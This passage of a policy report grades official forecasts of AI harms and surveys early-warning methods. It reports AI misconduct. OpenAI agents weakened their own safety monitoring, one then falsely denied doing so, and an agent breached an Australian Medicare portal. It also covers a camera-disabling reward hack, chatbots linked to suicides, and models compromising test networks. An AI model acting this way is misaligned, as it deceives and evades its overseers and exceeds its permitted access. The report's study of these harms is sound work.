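The council told federal agencies to test such tools for fairness, and to review their grants to states and cities so that the money went to tools backed by evidence. Later events confirmed the concern. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that learned from ten years of mostly male applicants and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud during a period when it used a risk model that took nationality into account. Officials' harsh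 application of the rules also caused much of the harm, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Staff also discussed AI systems that do something other than what their designers wanted. They quoted a list of such problems from a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera, and one rewarded for speed might knock over a vase. The council said that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if engineers could not be confident of controlling it. But its only recommendation on the subject was that professional societies develop the field of AI safety engineering.

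The council ranked more extreme loss of control much lower. It thought AI with human-level general abilities was "very unlikely" within 20 years and said worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The fastest response was on jobs. The council asked for a further study by the end of the year, and the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) ten weeks later, on 20 December. It is too early to judge the council's forecast that automation could widen the pay gap between less-educated and more-educated workers.

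The written comments to the White House disagreed about human control of AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a blog post by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies AI risk, quotes several of them. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for research on how to interrupt an AI system that has an incentive to resist. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence suggested that in some settings the government might limit the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could supervise them. The US Chamber of Commerce responded to such fears by saying that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit".

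Officials also asked researchers how the government would know that general AI was approaching. In answers that MIRI quotes, the researchers suggested watching for success at broader and less structured tasks, for one method that could replace several, and for systems that applied what they had learned in one area to another. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 fitted all of these descriptions, though it did not have the general abilities of a person. It could translate, summarize, answer questions and write simple code, often after seeing only a few examples. The White House therefore had a reasonable list of signs four years early, and the National Science and Technology Council had recommended that a committee monitor milestones and report on them regularly, but the administration left office three months after drawing up the list.

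### What the House of Lords expected in 2018

The House of Lords select committee report *AI in the UK* (April 2018) opens with an imaginary day. An MP says that someone has copied her face into a video in which she attacks her party leader, and experts argue about whether the video is real. You receive an email asking for your bank details, and it imitates your partner's writing style so well that you hesitate before deleting it.

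Both predictions were accurate. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss buying votes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a finance chief, were fake. The committee had expected such fakes because AI made it cheap and easy to manipulate footage and voices, and it wanted the government and Ofcom to commission research urgently.

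The committee went further and warned of a world where "nothing we see or hear can be taken on trust". That has not happened. Fakes are common, but researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that they changed the result of the 2024 American election. As with the Russian posts of 2016, officials predicted the attempts to sway voters better than their effects.

The Lords committee also foresaw cyberattacks that use AI. Witnesses explained that tailoring a fraudulent email to each victim took a lot of work, which AI could automate. NCC Group, a security company, thought attackers would inevitably use AI once it became worthwhile. The committee criticized the government's draft cybersecurity strategy for mentioning the opportunities of AI but not the dangers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about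 30 organizations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation.

The committee was much less alert to the risks of conversation with machines. In its imaginary day, you phone your bank and talk to a helpful person called Sarah, then realize that she is software, which unnerves you a little but doesn't really bother you. The passage resembles ENISA's story about Kristie, who enjoyed online shops' suggestions. Maja Pantic, a professor at Imperial College London, told the committee that social media contributed to eating disorders and serious mental illness in children and that AI would make this worse. The Charities Aid Foundation feared that AI assistants would narrow what people saw and leave them more isolated. The committee responded to Pantic's warning in its chapter on schools by recommending more teaching about the social effects of computing.

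The committee concluded that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. It asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify who would be liable when an AI system did harm. Karen Yeung, a law professor who gave evidence to the committee, expected the courts to find an answer eventually, but said that by then "somebody will have been harmed already".

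Ministers replied to the inquiry within three months, in the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018). Two and a half years after the inquiry, another Lords committee checked what they had done and found that the government still needed to coordinate its policy and move from defining AI ethics to applying them (House of Lords, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020).

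### Sorting AI by its intended use

The European Commission had decided by February 2020 that Europe needed a law. Its white paper proposed compulsory rules for AI that was high-risk in both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use. Software for hiring would count as high-risk in any sector. The consultation on the paper drew 1,215 replies. About 90 percent of respondents rated breaches of fundamental rights as an important concern, and 87 percent said the same of discrimination. The questionnaire's list of concerns did not include emotional dependence, although respondents could add their own.

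The Commission did show real insight into dependence in a report it published with the white paper, though the insight concerned humanoid robots, which hardly anyone owned. The report said that living or working with these robots might endanger people's mental health, and suggested that manufacturers might have to consider the harm to vulnerable users such as elderly people in care.

The proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, dropped the test by sector and sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose. This meant the use that the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. There were four levels:

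- **Banned:** a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm
- **High-risk:** AI in certain regulated products, and uses in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control
- **Disclosure only:** chatbots, whose users had to know they were talking to a machine, and deepfakes, which needed a label
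- **Everything else:** no new duties

Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee and stop the system. These requirements were a strong answer to the problem of biased decisions that White House staff had described in 2016. The weaknesses were at the disclosure level, where software for making deepfakes needed only a label, even though police tools for detecting them were on the high-risk list.

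A general-purpose AI model did not fit this scheme because it has no single intended purpose and can be built into many products. Suppose a company sells a text-writing model, and a recruiter uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The recruiter becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must answer for the training data, which only the model's developer has seen. The developer has few duties, or none. If a teenager uses the model directly to talk about wanting to die, the only rule that clearly applies is that the teenager must know it is a machine.

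*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper on AI regulation, argues that fixed categories fail in general because people keep adapting and recombining systems after regulators have classified them. It adds that developers may describe their products in whatever way attracts the fewest duties. Paz tests neither claim against actual cases, and the objection can be taken too far, since sorting by use worked well for tools that do one job, and officials had mostly seen such tools when they began. The Commission had less excuse on general-purpose models, because GPT-3 had been available to developers for ten months when the proposal appeared.

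The proposal let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas already on the list, which did not include companionship.

### What lawmakers added

Negotiations took three years, which turned out to be useful because the treatment of general-purpose systems changed along the way. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, proposed stating that the Act did not cover general-purpose systems by themselves. France, which chaired next, reversed this in 2022. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed on a position that placed some requirements on such systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for stricter rules on what it called foundation models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising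 AI companies of their own. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

The final text of the EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Every developer must document its model, help the companies that build on it to understand it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The final text also broadened the ban on manipulation to cover techniques that distort people's behavior even if nobody intended this.

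If lawmakers had passed the EU's AI Act within 18 months of its proposal, they would have finished just before ChatGPT's release and left out the kind of model behind it. The addition of rules for such models therefore owed as much to luck as to foresight, although a slower law also leaves people unprotected for longer. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

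| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are talking to a machine; power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent |
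| 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The duties on hiring software, the best-foreseen harm of all, will therefore start more than 11 years after White House staff explained the problem.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Wu writes about several suicides and attempted suicides, mostly by children, that people have linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that the app encouraged his dependence and did too little when he talked about suicide. The companies argued that a chatbot's words were protected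 speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

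Lawsuits give one side's account, and a suicide usually has several causes, but there is some wider evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This does not show that the chatbot made anyone worse, since a very large service will have many distressed users. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT with about 1,000 adults, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the loneliness may have come first, a problem shared by much of the research on Instagram.

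The harm counts as having occurred, though its scale is unknown. The Lords and the European Commission partly foresaw it. None of the White House report's 23 recommendations deals with it. In 2016, few people would have expected a machine to hold a convincing conversation for months.

Regulators responded faster to AI chatbots than they had to social media. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affected children. It used its power to demand information for a study, which doesn't require accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies made money from engagement, how they approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after launch. In 2008, FTC staff did not ask the question about engagement. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires operators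 of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets families sue. In the EU, a revised product liability directive will cover software and medically recognized psychological harm for products sold after 9 December 2026.

After the lawsuits, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

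### Sexual images of real people

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted pornographic videos on Reddit in late 2017, using software to add actresses' faces. In 2019, the company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

This use was therefore already known when the Lords committee published its report in April 2018. A footnote to the story about the MP mentions software that lets people with little skill swap faces into existing footage, but the committee's discussion is about politics and news. In 2021 the European Commission likewise treated deepfakes as deception, for which a label is a sensible remedy. A label doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a naked picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

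By 2023, fake nudes made with AI were appearing in schools. More than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. The largest episode began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation.

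Lawmakers have since turned to the harm that occurred. A US law of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The EU's May 2026 agreement includes a ban on AI made to create such images, five years after the AI Act was proposed.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating software, often with little supervision. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. On 20 October it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of these agents then falsely denied this. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign", meaning excessive persistence at a task, but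 it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

In the most serious case affecting an outsider, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European authorities, but Australia had no comparable rule.

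These cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decided which ones to publish and a company that looks harder will find more. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them at all.

The 2016 White House report gave the example of a robot that switches off its camera to avoid seeing a mess. This resembles an agent that weakens the monitoring around it, though the robot was chasing a reward and nobody knows what led to OpenAI's cases. But White House staff connected safety mainly with physical machines, and their recommendation put no duty on the companies building them. The Lords committee said that a system that "learns and evolves of its own accord" might do harm, but asked only who would pay. The Commission's proposal required a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that writes software or looks things up is usually outside that group. All three partly foresaw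 the harm, and the White House report came nearest to a higher grade.

The EU has since done better. A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 names loss of control among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation mostly in terms of large populations and important decision-makers, so the manipulation of one lonely teenager would still not fit the definition easily.

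### The grades for AI

| Harm | White House, 2016 | House of Lords, 2018 | European Commission, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen |
| Fake footage used to deceive | Missed | Foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Sexual images made without consent | Missed | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Dependence on chatbots and self-harm | Missed | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
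| Agents exceeding their instructions | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen | Partly foreseen |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Partly foreseen | Foreseen | Not graded |

The two "partly foreseen" grades for sexual images are generous, because the rules described the forgery of real people's images but did not mention that most forgers were making sexual ones.

Of the 17 grades, 5 are "foreseen", 9 are "partly foreseen" and 3 are "missed". These proportions are close to those for social media, but so few grades from a handful of documents cannot show whether officials have become better or worse at foreseeing harms. Officials also fell short in similar ways, ranking harms too low and leaving out mechanisms. They again did badly on the slow harm from many private conversations. Their remedy was also weak again, since telling people that they are talking to a machine is close to the privacy notices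 of 2012.

However, victims' ability to complain explains less here than it did for social media. All three governments foresaw the harm from biased hiring programs, even though people rejected by one usually never learn that it was biased. Officials mostly overlooked teenage girls whose classmates use AI to make nude pictures of them, and those victims know what has happened.

Early rules probably anticipated biased decisions well for other reasons, because discrimination was already illegal and outsiders could measure it. ProPublica used a public records request to get the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, then compared them with who was later charged with new crimes. The company that sold the scores disputed the analysis, but both sides could see the evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same with ChatGPT conversations. The neglect of sexual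 deepfakes is harder to explain this way, because anyone could find them. Officials in 2018 who were worried about elections seem to have treated a new technique for forging videos as a threat to them.

Some harms are still missing from the official lists. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Their categories covered the risks experts had already listed and added finer ones the experts had overlooked. Complaints about agents breaching privacy and security grew steadily over the period. So did grief among people whose AI companions had been discontinued by the companies that ran them, a danger none of the four documents had mentioned. Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the public, and when the researchers checked a sample,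 about three in ten of the posts the model had picked out were not about harm from AI. Still, regulators could have read the posts, since they were public.

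## Methods for finding AI harms earlier

Regulators could have read those Reddit posts, but nobody had the job of doing so. Six methods might help officials find harms sooner, each addressing a different weakness in regulators' record on social media. Governments, companies or researchers have already tried most of them, so there is some evidence about how well they work.

### Collecting incidents and complaints

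Campaigners in Myanmar who warned Facebook about hate speech had no regulator they could also warn. Incident reporting lets people report events to an official body, which records them in a standard form so that analysts can look for recurring causes. Two public collections already cover AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses an AI model to gather incidents from news around the world and has more than 17,000, according to Rowe and colleagues. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and has more than 1,600 reports.

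Both depend on somebody noticing an event and writing about it. A newspaper might report a leaked customer list, but not a student gradually losing the ability to write without a chatbot, because there is no single event to report.

Rowe and colleagues tried to fill this gap in October 2026 by sorting complaints automatically:

1. They collected 5.7 million posts from the 1,000 Reddit forums where the largest share of posts concerned harm from AI.
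2. An AI model picked out the 575,000 posts that described such a harm.
3. The model recorded who was affected and how serious the writer thought the harm was, then wrote a short summary.
4. It extracted short descriptions of problems from the summaries, merged the duplicates, and arranged them in 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing list of risks to copy.
5. It assigned every post to categories, so the researchers could see which complaints were growing.

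To measure accuracy, two researchers checked 50 posts the model had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The model was right about 84 of them. Fifteen of the accepted posts were not about harm from AI, and one of the rejected posts was. Rowe and colleagues calculate from this that the model finds 97 percent of relevant posts, but that figure is too high because rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one in the full collection. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was also a mistake, the model missed up to 100,000 relevant posts and found only about four in five. One error is too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

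The method picked up harms quickly. Posts grieving for a lost AI companion jumped within days when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, and again when it withdrew GPT-4o for good in February 2026. The method was weaker on harms to society as a whole. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks on a list by experts at MIT, partly covered eight and left out three, including the concentration of power.

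Rowe and colleagues did not test whether a rise in complaints predicts serious harm later. About 45 percent of the posts expressed general frustration with a product, which is rarely a matter for a regulator. People who depend on a chatbot may be happy with it and have no reason to post. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to ask a company questions, but not enough evidence to justify a rule.

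### Making companies look for harm

Complaints can't reveal what only a company knows, such as what Instagram showed to depressed teenagers. The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest attempt so far to make companies look for harm themselves and publish what they find. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, sets out what these services must do, which amounts to a yearly cycle:

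1. The company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, including its algorithms. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.
2. It takes measures to reduce the risks.
3. An independent auditor, whom the company hires, checks whether it has complied.
4. The company publishes reports and gives researchers access to data.
5. The European Commission can investigate, order changes, and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

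This closely resembles the cycle that Woods and Perrin proposed in Britain, and the list of risks is broad enough to include a feed that keeps children awake. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* found that the first assessments added little, if anything, to what companies had already published in their content policies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticized them for largely neglecting the design of the platforms, which most official forecasts of the 2000s also left out.

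*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil liberties group in The Hague, compared three rounds of risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The later ones were easier to read but not meaningfully better in content. TikTok, for example, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights "medium" without explaining how it reached that rating.

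ECNL also compared the companies' claims with their own statistics. In the first half of 2025, users appealed 483,750 of YouTube's moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million of the 3 million items whose removal users appealed, yet reported that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate. Both of TikTok's figures could be true, because people whose posts deserved removal may rarely appeal, but TikTok did not discuss the gap in its risk report.

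Regulators can't easily compare the companies' reports. Watolla (2026) found in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that Snapchat rated the severity of a risk on a three-point scale, Pinterest on a four-point scale and Meta on a five-point scale, while Google used no scale. A parent or official can't use these reports to find out whether Snapchat is riskier than Instagram for a 14-year-old.

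### Who checks the assessments

The auditors have been stricter than one might expect, given that the companies they audit pay them. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every audit in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, as did 19 of the 21 published in the next round. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, reports that negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. The two counts probably differ so much because KPMG looked at each legal duty separately, while a single failure makes a whole audit negative.

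But the auditors' independence is fragile. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risks, and X then hired a different firm. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). Even an honest audit can fail to change what a company does. Pornhub kept FTI, which in 2026 rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

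On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission is right, Meta's assessments failed because the company did too little about a harm it had foreseen. Officials often did the same with privacy and bullying.

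X's assessments failed at an earlier stage, and they show that a company that chooses what to assess can leave out its riskiest product. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the platform. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X's 2026 report does say that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the report mostly treats these images as a problem created elsewhere.

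The law is nevertheless starting to cover the harms that early AI rules overlooked. In its 2026 assessment, Google added the risks that people turn to AI when they are thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must assess its effect on users' mental well-being. The Commission had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Companion apps with fewer than 45 million European users remain outside these rules. In November the EU also told TikTok to change its feed, which was the kind that Molly Russell's inquest had described four years earlier (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

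### Opening the data to outsiders

Researchers with their own access to the data could check a company's assessment instead of relying on its summary. Access became harder just as the EU's Digital Services Act was coming into force. Twitter (now X) ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year (Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026)). The Act gives approved researchers a right to data, but enforcing it has been slow. The European Commission did not accept X's plan for complying until July 2026, and it gave the company six more months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)).

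The law's wording is also a problem because the Act never defines "data", which lets companies offer anonymous totals in a format they have chosen (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). Totals are useful for counting scam advertisements, but they would not have shown how the conversations of a boy like Adam Raine changed over several months. The full conversations are among the most private records a company holds. Researchers would probably have to read them in a secure facility, with names removed, or ask users to donate them. Either approach is slower than downloading public posts, and people in distress may be the least likely to donate.

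### Testing models before release

Regulators had no way to examine a new ranking system before Facebook introduced it, but a public body can test an AI model before or soon after its release. The best example is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023. The institute gives a model a goal and a starting point inside a simulated company network, then lets it work unaided. It repeats the attempt several times, records how often the model takes over the network, and does the same with later models. It has built several networks of increasing difficulty, so the results form a trend.

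AI models have quickly become better at attacking networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. That network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

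The conditions favored the attacker because the company's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do in good conditions, not how many real companies they will damage. Even so, a minister today can see which model crossed which threshold, in which month and at what cost, whereas the House of Lords committee of 2018 could only say that criminals were likely to use AI for hacking.

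Tests of this kind are poorly suited to detecting harms that come from long use by many people. Suppose that three months of nightly conversation with a chatbot pushes one user in 10,000 into a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. A trial that follows 1,000 volunteers for the full three months has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one such case. It would need about 30,000 volunteers to have a 95 percent chance, and even then nobody could tell one extra crisis from those that happen anyway. If 100 million people used the chatbot this way, 10,000 would be harmed. Drug regulators have the same problem, which is one reason they keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

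Some harms also depend on what other people do, as when classmates pass around a fake nude. Others come from the release itself. In August 2025, people grieved when OpenAI replaced the model they were used to, and testing the new model could not have revealed that harm.

Gradual releases would help find some harms earlier. The company gives a new feature to a randomly chosen group, withholds it from another, and follows both for several months. Meta already did this with Reels, but the result that mattered in court was how long people stayed on the app. A regulator could require the company to measure sleep, loneliness and self-harm as well. Such an experiment needs very large groups to detect rare harms, however, and would still miss effects on people who don't use the product.

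### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts with a date and a probability can be checked, unlike most official warnings, which are rarely put in a form that anyone could prove wrong. Officials first turn a worry into a question with a definite answer, such as whether more than 5 percent of British teenagers will say in Ofcom's 2028 survey that they talk to a chatbot about their feelings every day. Forecasters then give probabilities, and officials score the forecasts after the date has passed.

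The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. One forecast proves little, as Fischhoff said of nuclear war in the 1960s, but a hundred forecasts show whether events that someone rates at 10 percent happen about one time in ten.

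Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. They expected a score of 12.7 percent on problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model scored 50.3 percent. On a broad test of knowledge they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was 67.5 percent. They slightly overestimated progress on safety, expecting 70.4 percent on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering, where the best system scored 66.6 percent.

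A larger check had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) about many kinds of risk. When it scored the short-term answers in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had underestimated it more, giving a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. The groups' Brier scores on that question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast. The tournament did not settle the argument about extinction, because people who feared it were no more or less accurate on the short-term questions than people who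 did not.

Forecasts are more useful when they link a measurable AI ability to a harm. In another survey by the institute, specialists in biology and biosecurity typically put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. They said the risk would rise to 1.5 percent if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a difficult laboratory test. Most of them expected this only after 2030, but a model reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. Although the experts had misjudged the date badly, they had already estimated how much the risk would rise, so officials did not have to start from scratch in deciding how worried to be.

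Forecasters have mostly expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, so an agency could plan for them to arrive sooner than forecast. The same correction would not suit forecasts of harm, which can be too high, as the fears about fake videos in the 2024 American election were. Forecasts of rare disasters also take a long time to score. And forecasters answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask; in 2016, nobody was forecasting whether teenagers would confide in chatbots.

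### Asking the people affected

The 2008 consultation heard from youth panels and charities, and it ranked the risks to children better than FTC staff, who relied mainly on invited professionals. This is a small piece of evidence that the people affected notice things officials don't. The World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (2026), a guide to foresight about online safety, tries to make their views part of routine work. Australia's online safety commissioner was among those who signed its foreword.

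The guide applies its method to cheap AI kits that let criminals imitate a trusted person's voice or face during a call. A team would go through six stages, which the Forum calls pillars:

1. **Frame and govern.** Write down which decision the work is for, who will make it, and whose experience and which regions it must represent.
2. **Sense.** Look for early signs, partly through a standing contact point for researchers and campaigners, with a faster route for urgent warnings.
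3. **Model.** Work out how the harm could start and spread.
4. **Assess readiness.** Check whether the organization could prevent, detect and respond to it.
5. **Install early warning.** Agree in advance which changes would trigger action.
6. **Synthesize.** Put the results on a short "harm card" for the people who decide.

The card then points to one of four responses. If existing protections cover the harm, the team tightens them. If the team is unsure whether they do, it runs tests. If they don't, the team builds new protections before many people are exposed. If nobody can predict how the harm will develop, the team sets tripwires and makes sure victims can get help.

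Under the second stage, someone would have had the job of answering the campaigners in Myanmar. The guide also gives a good reason to listen to other countries. Governments define harms differently, so an organization that looks only for harms its own law recognizes may miss a pattern already familiar elsewhere.

The Forum based the stages on the practices of organizations it consulted, so they show what experienced teams do but not whether those practices prevent harm. The stages also leave a gap by concentrating on changes outside the company, such as new criminal tactics, on the grounds that most organizations already assess their own products. X's reports on Grok suggest that this confidence is misplaced. The guide mentions that people can slowly become dependent on a chatbot, but it mostly covers criminals who might exploit such trust, much as ENISA's experts concentrated on bullies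 and predators.

Consultation can also become a formality. ECNL found that X's list of the groups it had consulted was mostly governments and police forces. Facebook named the subjects people had raised, such as women's safety, without reporting what they said. TikTok mentioned attending a digital rights conference but not what it had learned there. A simple remedy would be to require each company to publish the main criticisms it received and what it changed in response. This would embarrass a company that changed nothing and let groups see whether taking part was worth their time.

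### Rules that come up for review

Review dates and powers to update a list of risks let regulators correct a rule when forecasts go out of date, without waiting for a scandal. This is the corrigibility that Collingridge wanted. The American rule on children's privacy is a useful test because it had both. The law required the FTC to review the rule after five years. The agency did so in 2005, when Facebook was still a site for students, and left the rule unchanged. In 2010 it began another review five years ahead of schedule, because smartphones and social networks had changed how children used the internet. The revised rule, which took effect in July 2013 without a new law from Congress, added photographs, location and tracking identifiers to the data that needed a parent's consent.

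The fixed date therefore came at the wrong time, and the review that mattered was the one officials started because they had noticed a change. The next major revision took effect only in 2025. A sensible rule would require a review on a set date, so that officials cannot forget, and also after a trigger, such as reaching a certain number of users or a jump in complaints, so that they need not wait.

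The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. Without a new law, the Commission can add high-risk uses within the areas already listed and adjust the computing threshold for the most powerful models. A new ban needs legislation, which can be fairly quick. By August 2026 lawmakers had finalized amendments banning AI tools for making sexual images without consent (Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026)), and the ban took effect less than a year after the Grok images appeared.

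Reopening a law also lets people weaken it, as the delay to the high-risk rules in the same amendments showed. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions or should enforce the ones it has, since the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with the risk. Paz doubts that any fixed list can keep up, and so would treat each rule as an experiment, try it first in a computer simulation of how companies might react, and revise it afterward. This seems a reasonable way to find obvious loopholes, but Paz gives no example of a simulation that predicted companies' behavior correctly.

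### The cost of false alarms

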